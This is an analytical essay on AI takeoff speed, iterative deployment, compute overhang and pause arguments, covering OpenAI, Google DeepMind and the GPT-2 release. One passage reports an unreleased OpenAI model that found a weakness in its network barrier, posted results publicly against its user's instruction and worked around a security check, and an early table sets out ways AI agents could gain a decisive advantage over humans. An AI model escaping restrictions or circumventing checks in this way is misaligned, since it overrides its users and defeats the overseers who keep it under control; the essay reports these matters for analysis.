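Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, examined the phrase "first critical try" in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) and found that much of what it describes is harmless. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because a person who dies of poison can't learn from the mistake, but the chance of poison is tiny. People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in safer conditions similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the serious worry is that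 this kind of practice may not be possible for AI, because weaker systems may not resemble the dangerous ones closely enough and AI systems might actively work against the tests.

People who expect a gradual takeoff often reply that there will be no critical try, because AI systems will take on more of the world's work bit by bit and no single one will suddenly be able to seize control. They argue that developers can therefore release flawed systems, watch them fail and fix the problems in the next version, as Microsoft did after its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023 but hurt nobody.

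The strength of this reply depends on how AI systems might take control. Carlsmith calls the ability to kill or disempower all humans a "decisive strategic advantage" and distinguishes four ways AI agents could gain it.

| Kind of advantage | What would have to happen | Prospects of preventing it, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent takes over without help from other AI agents | Fairly good if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each agent |
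| Coordination | Several agents agree to act and succeed together | Worse, because people will probably need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Worse still, because it isn't enough to stop the agents communicating |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Better than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

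The gradualist reply is strongest against the worry that one agent could take over. Even there, gradual progress isn't quite enough, because a developer can improve steadily and still get far ahead of everyone else. Protection depends on other people and systems remaining strong enough to resist.

The reply is much weaker against the other dangers. Companies and armies may come to rely on superhuman AI agents for cyber defence, for fighting and for supervising other AI agents. This reliance could grow gradually, without any one release being decisive, until people could no longer recover if the agents acted together. A war or a natural disaster might also give many agents an opportunity to take over at once. Even if no single release has to be perfect, the released systems as a whole could still need to be trustworthy by some date that nobody can identify. Carlsmith notes that people may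 not know when a critical try is under way, and that each successive system might have only a somewhat better chance of taking over than the last.

Gradual practice may still be useful. Carlsmith notes that developers can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, including takeover attempts that they catch. But the premise requires dangerous tendencies to show up while the systems are weak, which depends partly on the systems' goals and whether they can hide them. Measuring how smoothly ability is rising can't show whether those tendencies will appear that early.

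Recovery also depends on the form of the release. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it. Once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can't recall them, even if AI progress is gradual. Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. Stability AI first offered the image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but its weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

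### New failures found without a public release

An episode inside OpenAI makes it less obvious that a company learns more about a model from millions of users than from its own employees. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, discusses an unreleased model that can work on its own for very long periods. Two months earlier, the company had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave a limited number of people inside the company access to the model and monitored what it did.

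The model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, its user told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, although the task's instructions called for posting them on a public website. After searching for about an hour, it found a weakness in the barrier meant to keep it off the outside network and posted the results on the public website. In another case, it worked around a security check and openly stated that it was doing so. Safeguards that examined one action at a time were poorly suited to this behavior because each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to a result no one would have approved.

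OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it. When engineers replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI evaluated the safeguards itself and published no counts, though it described some of the misses.

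The company concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is true if deployment includes use by a developer's own staff, but the public had no access to this model. A small group of monitored users exposed failures that the tests had missed. The episode is therefore evidence against the premise that a company must release a model publicly to discover failures of this kind, and good evidence for a period of limited use before any release.

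Developers can still learn things from public release that they can't learn from limited use. OpenAI's employees are unlikely to use a model for fraud, and they can't show how schools or employers will react to it. Some failures are also too rare for a small group to encounter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails badly once in ten million tasks. Employees who give it 10,000 tasks a day would see one such failure every 1,000 days on average, while a public that gives it 100 million tasks a day would see ten a day. Public release is a good way to find the failure if it is a rude reply, but a terrible way if it is a serious attack on a computer system.

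Between these extremes, a company can widen access in steps. *Staged release*, an overview of the practice, lists three ways: offering a weaker version first, admitting a small number of users, or initially disabling some features. It says these steps probably matter little when each model is only slightly better than those already available, but expects them to matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that a neutral outside body choose the early users, to bring in a wider range of uses and make testers less afraid of losing access if they publish unflattering results.

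All this makes sense whether or not progress is gradual. A company that feared a sudden jump would have even more reason to begin with a few monitored users, although the model that escaped its restrictions shows that internal use has dangers too. The forecast of gradual progress matters mainly at the next step, when the company decides to open a model to everyone because it expects the resulting failures to be small.

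Stewart also objected to OpenAI's statement that it treats safety as a science, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". He took this to mean that only building and releasing frontier models produces meaningful evidence about alignment, and compared it to a 1954 tobacco advertisement and a 1997 oil advertisement that used scientific uncertainty as a reason to carry on. OpenAI's position is milder than he suggests, since the word "just" implies that the company doesn't reject theory altogether. But he is right that people can sometimes foresee a danger well enough not to run an experiment, and developers have to rely more on such reasoning when the outcome would be harder to recover from.

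### Time to act on the lessons

Alexander wrote that a company that really wanted society to adjust step by step would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot the following February, and was expected to announce GPT-4 within months. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them. In Alexander's view, OpenAI was gradualist only in the sense that it didn't do years of secret research and then release everything at once.

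His waiting rule is too strict as it stands, because society never fully adapts to a technology and a company that waited for that would never release a second model. But the basic demand is sound, since lessons from one release are of little use for the next if they come after it.

Alexander's demand for long waits between models also conflicts with Trager's demand for small changes between them. If ability doubles every four months, monthly releases keep the changes small but leave hardly any time to study each model, while yearly releases allow a year of study but make each model eight times as able as the last. A developer can meet both demands only if the underlying progress slows. The speed of progress therefore matters to this argument even when there are no jumps.

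Some lessons take a long time to learn. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) notes that commercial aviation needed 50 years of iteration to cut deaths per distance travelled by a factor of about 100. The essay warns that there isn't that much time with AI, which might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade.

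Technical repairs can be much faster than institutional ones. OpenAI reported test results for the long-running model's new safeguards two months after announcing the mathematical discovery. But OpenAI controlled the model, who could use it, and the repair. A legislature, school system or hospital has to persuade many people before it can change anything, and often begins only after the harm is widely known.

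OpenAI's forecasts make it hard to believe that all of them will keep up. The same 2025 document that described continuous progress as reassuring also said that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and that OpenAI expects AGI's transformative effects to begin within a few years. Stewart called this a kind of doublespeak, because continuous progress can still be fast, and people may be unable to manage an upheaval even if they can predict it.

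OpenAI's two statements can both be true, as Davidson's smooth three-year takeoff shows. But together they undermine the argument for release, which assumes that progress will be slow as well as continuous. Continuity supports the claim that lessons carry over, but the expected speed casts doubt on the claim that anyone will have time to use them.

If a company learns from a release that it should stop, it can act on that lesson however slowly society moves. In Mowshowitz's view, iterative deployment works well only for a company that uses it partly to learn when to stop. A company that watches each release for signs that the next one would be too dangerous gets some benefit from continuity even when progress is fast. But without the kind of trigger that was missing in 2023, the company may see the warning and release the next model anyway.

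### ChatGPT and the race

OpenAI described the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test. It wrote that people who expected discontinuous progress thought the release was harmful to safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Mowshowitz thought this explanation missed the release's most important effects. ChatGPT set off a huge increase in the use of language models and in spending on them. It also brought OpenAI capital and attention and helped turn it into a product company. These effects, good or bad, have little to do with whether progress is continuous. A person could expect smooth progress and still regret the release because it made that progress faster.

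Alexander called this "burning timeline". In the year before his essay, the forecasting website Metaculus had moved its estimate for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, which would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and a forecast can change because people have learned something, even if no company has sped up progress. But even a much smaller acceleration could outweigh the benefits of a release. For example, if researchers need eight months to learn what they can from a model, and a successor would normally take twelve, they have four months to apply what they learned. If the release attracts enough money and competition to bring the successor in six months, it arrives before they have finished learning, and they lose those four months.

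In the reply that Alexander reconstructed on OpenAI's behalf, a careful developer should race ahead now so that it has a lead to use later, when the models are dangerous and extra months of safety research are worth more. He was sceptical because leads in AI had been short. A few months after OpenAI's early GPT models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had something comparable, and small start-ups matched its image generator DALL-E just as quickly. The plan also requires a company to stop after years of racing, when it would be most profitable to continue.

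The long-running model's unauthorized post is a small example of how quickly an advance can spread. It described an improved method for training a small language model in a public speed contest. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited the method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. This method was published, whereas a company can release a model without publishing how it trained it. Even then, rivals can learn from seeing what is possible and from studying the model's outputs.

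It is very hard to estimate how much any one release speeds up the race, because nobody can observe what rivals would have done without it. If they were about to release something similar, the release adds little. OpenAI's safety framework, updated in April 2025, allowed for this reasoning. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That can be a defensible judgement about marginal risk, but it depends on what competitors do, and a company that expected a sudden jump could make the same argument.

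### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 document cites the company's handling of GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, as one example of caution based on a belief in sudden progress. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses. It released a much smaller version instead, and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

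MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought OpenAI's decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay that set out the case for release, noted that OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right.

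The company then released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of adjustable values, or parameters, in the model.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described what OpenAI did during those nine months in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Four research institutions studied the model under agreements with the company. Among them, Cornell University tested how easily the model's text deceived people, and the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists might use it. OpenAI also monitored online forums where people might plan to misuse the model. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. It found no large-scale misuse,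 though Solaiman and colleagues warned that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe.

In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that findings from a partner or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change that plan. This signpost was looser than Dewar would want, since it had no threshold. It was still more specific than the 2023 promise because it identified the evidence that might stop a particular release.

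Six years later, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of how a developer that believes in a discontinuous world treats a system with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power. Mowshowitz quoted a different version of the passage, in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release the model". The company's page now reads "initially didn't release", which suggests that OpenAI edited it. The word "initially" matters because OpenAI released the full model within nine months.

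Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped write the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Nolan, he said that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also said that no part of the decision rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

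The published record from 2019 mostly supports him. OpenAI's stated worries were fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. A language model might make all of these cheaper without any leap towards AGI. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that staggered releases let OpenAI use findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones. This assumes that lessons carry over from one model to the next, an assumption OpenAI now associates with a belief in continuous progress.

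OpenAI's account has some basis, though. The company treated GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal, saying that the problems of large models would grow and that it hoped the experience would help the field with later publication decisions. Some people inside the company may also have had a sudden takeoff in mind, as Sutskever did in 2016, without writing it into the report. The feared misuse did not appear on any large scale during the staged release. Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the report, looked back critically at GPT-2 in a 2024 piece that the programmer Simon Willison excerpted. Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policies, although he still thought that governments should monitor AI's progress and its effects on society.

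However, rehearsing for stronger models makes sense whether progress is expected to be gradual or sudden, and a precaution can be right even if the danger turns out to be small. Mowshowitz made the second point about GPT-2. Critics had demanded that OpenAI publish the full model at once, when nobody knew what the effects would be. Releasing it in stages gave OpenAI a chance to find out while it could still stop.

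Brundage was worried about how OpenAI would use the story in future. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which people who raise concerns look alarmist and the company should "just keep shipping" unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Stewart made a similar complaint, arguing that a company that says its product might cause human extinction should have to show that it won't.

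The reasons OpenAI gave in 2019 for holding back GPT-2 did not depend on a sudden jump in AI progress. Yet its later account suggests that it was cautious because it expected a jump, and that it can release models more freely now that it expects continuous progress. If OpenAI held GPT-2 back because people might misuse it and because each stage of the release could inform the next, then coming to believe in continuous progress gave it no reason to be less careful with later models.

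## The argument that slowing down would cause a larger jump later

OpenAI argued in 2023 that slowing AI development could make later progress more sudden, because computing power would accumulate while developers waited and progress could jump once they started using it. On this reasoning, a company worried about a sudden jump should develop models faster, even though slowing down would seem to give developers and governments more time to learn from each one.

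### How a compute overhang builds up

The idea of an overhang didn't originally involve a pause. In *Hardware overhang*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might progress, describes a world that already has enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone develops the software for the first one. If the owners switch their machines to the new software, one powerful system quickly becomes many.

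In debates about pausing AI, the overhang comes from stopping work deliberately. Jeffrey Heninger described the concern in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Suppose governments ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chip makers keep improving their products. When the ban is completely lifted, developers can train models with far more computing power than anyone has used before, and capabilities rise very fast until they return to their old trend. The world ends up with the same AI, but safety researchers have had less time to work with each generation of models and the public has had less time to get used to them.

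Capabilities might not catch up after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) compares two simple models. In one, developers return to the curve they would have been on without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so the pause delays all later progress. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere in between, but didn't know where.

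### The "safest quadrant"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the company's version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He sorted possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff. Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to lead to a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and to adapt.

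In quotations from 2023, this passage appears in a footnote. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's page has the footnote markers but not the footnotes, so the passage's absence doesn't show that OpenAI withdrew it.

OpenAI didn't oppose every slowdown. In the same document, Altman wrote that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and that the most advanced of them might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. Such a limit would also leave chips unused, so OpenAI's position was that developers should use the available chips now and slow down later, when the models are more dangerous.

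### The case for hurrying

Two writers outside OpenAI wrote a fuller defence of this position in 2023. They wanted an argument that Altman would recognise as his own, though neither fully accepted its conclusion. They conceded that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be even safer, because the world would have just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. Their argument for hurrying was that a slow takeoff might not be possible later.

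One reason was that coordination seemed easier while there were few developers. In 2023 the leading companies were a handful of Western firms, most of which acknowledged that AI could be dangerous. Training a leading model also took so much hardware that it was obvious who was doing it. As AI became more profitable and cheaper to develop, more companies would join, including Chinese ones, and the newcomers might be less cautious. That would make it harder to reach an agreement to slow down in the middle of a takeoff.

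The other reason was that developers were already using much of the suitable hardware, so they couldn't suddenly scale up a great deal. A new chip technology or a surge of investment might later let them do so. A ban on large training runs would also make a sudden scale-up possible, since chips would accumulate while it lasted.

These reasons justify hurrying only if time during a takeoff is more useful than time before it. The defenders thought it was, because people learn more from real systems than from predictions. OpenAI gave much the same reason for iterative deployment.

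Alexander reconstructed a similar argument about software. If researchers work hard on AI now, they will find most of the easy improvements to algorithms, and further progress will require bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. If they hold back, an AI somewhat smarter than people might find those improvements itself and become vastly smarter before anyone noticed. But he doubted that gaining a little time later was worth losing a lot of time now. The safety researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing models, and one of them told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

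OpenAI's argument also assumes that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that the pace of work today helps determine which by changing how much computing power sits unused. If an unforeseen discovery will cause a jump however many chips are idle, hurrying only makes the jump happen sooner. If progress will be slow in any case, there is no need to hurry to prevent a jump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think developers can face a hardware overhang even if they keep every chip busy. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power to run. It might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand AIs to think much faster than people. They point out that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as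 a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. They add that once training ends, the hardware used to train a model is free to run copies of it.

The coordination argument has weakened since 2023. One reader of *Planning for AGI and beyond* accepted that short timelines could help with coordination, but only if companies were really trying to coordinate. The reader thought that releasing ChatGPT had made this harder. China also matters more now. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making AI's risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary, which means an agreement among a few Western companies would no longer be enough.

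### A two-year pause in numbers

The size of the jump after a pause depends mainly on how fast the supply of chips grows during it. Suppose usable computing power grows fourfold a year, and all developers stop training stronger models for two years. If chip makers carry on as before, developers will restart with 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. But if the pause also discourages investment in chips, so that computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year, they will have 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as much.

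Suppose AI becomes dangerous when a training run uses 64 times as much computing power as today's largest. For simplicity, the example assumes that software doesn't improve, that developers can use all the new chips as soon as the pause ends, and that growth then returns to fourfold a year.

| | No pause | Pause, chip supply unaffected | Pause, chip investment falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power available after two years, relative to today | 16 | 16 | 2.25 |
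| Years until the dangerous level | 3 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Years spent working with models stronger than today's before then | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |

If chip supply is unaffected, the pause doesn't delay when models reach the dangerous level. Researchers get two more years with today's models and two fewer with stronger ones. Anyone who thinks researchers learn more from stronger models therefore has a reason to oppose a pause like this.

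If chip investment falls, the dangerous level arrives 1.4 years later. Researchers again get two more years with today's models, but lose only about seven months with stronger ones. The pause is then worthwhile unless a month with stronger models is worth more than about 3.4 months with today's.

How the pause ends also matters. Instead of removing the limit at once, a regulator could let developers double the size of their training runs every six months. Developers would then follow the same path as without a pause, but two years later, and researchers would get their full three years with stronger models. But unused chips would be available to anyone who broke the rules. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, worried that if a cap on training runs lasted a decade or more, a rogue developer could easily build a much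 more powerful AI than anyone else's.

### Would the supply of chips keep growing?

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that the resources that feed an overhang would grow more slowly during a pause. It lists what a pause would reduce: research on better chips, production of existing ones, investment in the tools for large training runs, and the number of people entering the field. Developers need all of these to make progress, and they would have to rebuild some of them one after another. The essay also argues that an overhang does harm only if developers use it up faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause. If a slow takeoff would have taken only a couple of years, they would have to use up the overhang within months for much time to be lost.

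A commenter replied with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would give developers 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Equally fast improvements in software would raise this to 4,096 times. If the largest developers also became willing to double their spending each year, the first training run after the pause could use about 32,000 times as much effective computing power.

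That number is alarming, but it needs to be compared with the increase that would have happened without a pause. The commenter estimated that the largest runs had historically grown threefold a year. If that growth came from spending and continued, the total increase over three years would be about 110,000 times. On these assumptions, a three-year pause would leave developers only about four months behind, because they would make nearly three years of progress in one step when it ended. This is very close to the worst case in the table.

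The two sides mostly disagreed about who buys chips. The essay's defender doubted that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would ignore AI companies' expected purchases when planning production. The commenter replied that Nvidia had built its business on video games, and that demand for running existing models would keep growing even if nobody trained larger ones. Another reader thought that a ban covering only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem unsolved.

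The commenter's point about demand is stronger now because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use far more computing power than chatbots. Thompson wrote in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that agents need all the computing power that companies are building. If so, chip makers would still have plenty of customers during a pause in training, and the supply of chips might grow almost as fast as before.

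But chips that serve customers aren't idle, and switching them back to research would disrupt that service. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI down by making companies move computing power away from research on capabilities. In its example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for this research from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Reversing the change would more than triple the company's research computing, but it would take away most of the chips its customers were paying to use. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

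Other proposals limit the chips themselves. The campaign group PauseAI takes the overhang concern seriously and says in *Mitigating pause failures* that it would also pause relevant hardware improvements. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to jointly control the supply of new chips. Only a few companies can design AI chips and only a few factories can make them, so controlling the supply would be easier than monitoring every researcher. If the supply stopped growing, the factor of 16 in the example would fall to 1.

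Software could keep improving during a pause on chips. Carlsmith (2026) noted in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor or prevent than access to computing power. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape the restrictions become more dangerous. Even a pause that controlled chips perfectly could therefore end with a jump, though a smaller one than if chips had kept improving too.

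### Precedents from other technologies

Heninger looked for cases in which something external halted a technology's progress while its inputs kept improving, and the technology then caught up. He found no good example in several hundred graphs of technological progress.

The land speed record was the closest case to a slowdown followed by a larger jump. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and progress didn't really resume until 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other work, but it also produced the jet engine, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They still didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

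Heninger suggested several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom repeal a restriction completely. In 1974, for example, scientists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, and the next year they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. A ban also makes investors and talented people go elsewhere. And if a technology accounts for much of the demand for its main input, pausing the technology slows progress on the input too. By contrast, racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so the lack of new records didn't affect engine makers.

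One reply to AI Impacts was that AI may differ from most technologies, which are held back by the difficulty of improving the technology itself. AI may be held back mainly by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This difference makes the history weaker evidence about AI, and Heninger still considered an overhang plausible enough to worry about. But his search does put the burden of proof on people who expect a jump after a pause.

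### Altman's plan to build more chips

A company that wants to avoid an overhang shouldn't want the chip supply to grow faster, so Altman's behaviour is a test of how much the argument mattered to OpenAI.

In February 2024, a year after Altman's statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise as much as $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, published in Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely predicted that Altman would raise far less, but noted that even 1% of that sum would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. He argued that the plan contradicted OpenAI's reason for hurrying, since more chips would enlarge the overhang that Altman claimed to worry about. He invited Altman to explain any change of mind.

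Altman seems not to have answered, but some readers defended the plan in the LessWrong discussion. One argued that heavy investment would make a slow takeoff more likely. Christiano's version of a slow takeoff involves trillions of dollars of spending before AGI arrives. In a world already full of capable AI, the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power.

A critic answered with two thought experiments. If all the technical and economic progress of the next century happened overnight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow after a one-day takeoff, so reaching it sooner doesn't always make the takeoff slower. If everyone hibernated for twenty years, AI would arrive twenty years later but the takeoff would be just as fast. The critic argued that what matters is the factor limiting AI progress. If that is the number of chips, as Altman's own argument implied, then he should above all avoid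 making chips more plentiful. The defender admitted to perhaps getting "carried away", and said that if the United States were going to spend $7 trillion on AI, it would be better to spend half on research on controllable AI than to spend it all on chip factories.

A reader who worked on AI chips had a better defence. The reader argued that an overhang is dangerous because a large stock of computing power comes into use suddenly. If developers use each new chip as soon as it leaves the factory, they get immediate feedback and no stock builds up. This is right about sudden jumps, but OpenAI also wanted the takeoff to be slow. Suppose again that the dangerous level requires 64 times today's computing power. Developers would reach it in three years if the supply grew fourfold a year, but in only two if new factories let it grow eightfold, even with no chip idle.

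Altman's plans grew after 2024. Lovely noted that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion of computing deals in 2025. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar announced test results for Jalapeño, the first chip OpenAI designed for running models. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that Altman's argument was a hollow excuse.

OpenAI cited the risk of an overhang as a reason to build AI quickly, but kept expanding its computing power when the same risk was a reason not to. This is good evidence that its strategy didn't depend on avoiding an overhang. Altman may still have been sincere in 2023 and later changed his mind, or decided that keeping up with competitors mattered more.

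### Overhangs and rivals

Opponents of a pause still used the overhang argument in 2026, usually as one objection among many. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, listed it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) among more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He made it conditional on hardware and algorithms continuing to improve. In the extreme case, a pause would last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, when no government could control it. Bostrom also thought that a pause of a given length would probably do much more for safety if it came late, ideally after developers could build AGI but before they deployed it widely. OpenAI had taken a similar view in 2023, that the time to slow down was later.

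Carlsmith also mentioned overhangs, but he was more worried that an international slowdown would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, called it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. Leicht was more open to "pacing", in which governments or companies adjust the speed of development without stopping it. A slower pace still leaves some chips unused, but far fewer than a halt of the same length would.

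Thompson used "overhang" differently, to mean the gap between what models could do and what people used them for. He argued that this gap had opened because models had improved so quickly, and that a slower pace would give AI companies time to close it, which would suit them commercially as well as address their safety concerns. The effect of slowing down on an "overhang" therefore depends on whether the term refers to unused computing power or to unused abilities of existing models.

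The overhang argument is also easy to confuse with the argument that rivals would catch up during a pause, though the two often lead to opposite conclusions. In the passage Lifland quoted, Dario Amodei opposes a general pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and not because of overhangs.

| Situation | Risk of a jump from unused chips | Risk that rivals catch up |
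|---|---|---|
| One leading company pauses alone | Low, because its competitors keep training | High |
| Every developer pauses, but chip production continues | High | Low, if nobody cheats |
| Every developer pauses and chip production stops | Lower, though software may still improve | Low, if nobody cheats |
| The leading country builds more chips during a slowdown | Higher | Lower |

OpenAI's decision in 2023 was closest to the first row. According to Alexander, its competitors were only a few months behind. If OpenAI had slowed down alone, its competitors would soon have been training models as large as the ones it had held back, and few chips would have gone unused. The overhang argument is therefore a reason to oppose a worldwide pause, but a weak reason for one company to hurry. A company in that position has more reason to worry about losing its lead, whether it expects takeoff to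 be slow or fast.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the United States was in a position to slow down because it had about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that hardware can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the country could regain speed if it needed to. Being able to speed up again quickly makes a slowdown safer for someone worried about China, but someone worried about an overhang fears the sudden jump this could cause.

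## Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

OpenAI cited gradual progress as a reason to release models but never said how large a jump would make it change course. Google DeepMind has been more explicit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's plan to prevent AGI from doing severe harm and lists the beliefs about AI progress that the plan relies on.

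One assumption Shah and colleagues make is "approximate continuity", which means that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. They do not assume that progress will be smooth over calendar time. They think AI could plausibly automate research and set off a runaway acceleration, and that by 2030 a single system might match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

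### What the assumption permits

If capabilities rise without jumps, a safety team can prepare for what models may be able to do after the next few rounds of scaling, and doesn't need defences that would hold against an AI of any strength. For example, if models are getting better at attacking computer systems, the company can improve its detection of misuse before those models become dangerous. It can also strengthen the isolated environments where models run before any model can copy itself out of them.

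The company still has to extrapolate trends, which requires knowing what its present models can do. Shah and colleagues value iterative deployment partly because users may discover an ability that the company overlooked.

Google DeepMind's researchers write that if AI progress were less predictable, the company would need wider safety margins. Crash programmes could deal with some surprises, but they cost too much to use routinely. "In the limit of unpredictability", adequate protection becomes "economically infeasible". The researchers think the company would very likely fail to foresee some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

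The safety plan therefore depends on continuity. Shah and colleagues say they would need to "fundamentally reconsider" it if a new way of building AI replaced the current one. They don't say whether Google DeepMind would then stop building or releasing stronger models. They note that never building AGI would prevent all harm from it, but they reject this option because it would give up massive benefits. A company that could no longer provide adequate protection might halt or might carry on with inadequate protection, so the decision to release models may not depend on continuity.

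### Three conditions for tolerable surprises

Shah and colleagues don't require perfect predictability. They consider sudden improvements acceptable under three conditions:

1. They are not too large. A model doesn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one jump.
2. They are not too frequent. The company can afford to deal with the few that happen.
3. They are not too general. A sudden improvement affects one narrow ability and not many at once.

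The limit on size reflects Shah and colleagues' view that for AI to do severe harm, it would have to carry out complex plans, which an unreliable model would fail to complete. The limit on generality relies on bottlenecks, since a model that suddenly became excellent at finding flaws in software might still be bad at planning an attack or avoiding detection.

Both arguments are weaker when people supply what the model lacks. Skilled hackers may need the model only to find the flaw, and can discard its failures even if nine attempts out of ten fail.

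These conditions leave a lot to judgement. Shah and colleagues treat a leap from chance to above 90% on a task as the most worrying kind, but they don't say how many surprises would be too frequent or how many abilities a jump would have to affect to be too general.

### The evidence available in 2025

Shah and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence for continuity, beginning with the history of technology. When thousands of researchers work on something, the work divides into many smaller problems. If ten independent lines of research each contribute one unit of progress a year and one triples its contribution, the yearly total rises only from ten units to twelve. If the problems depend on one another, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks.

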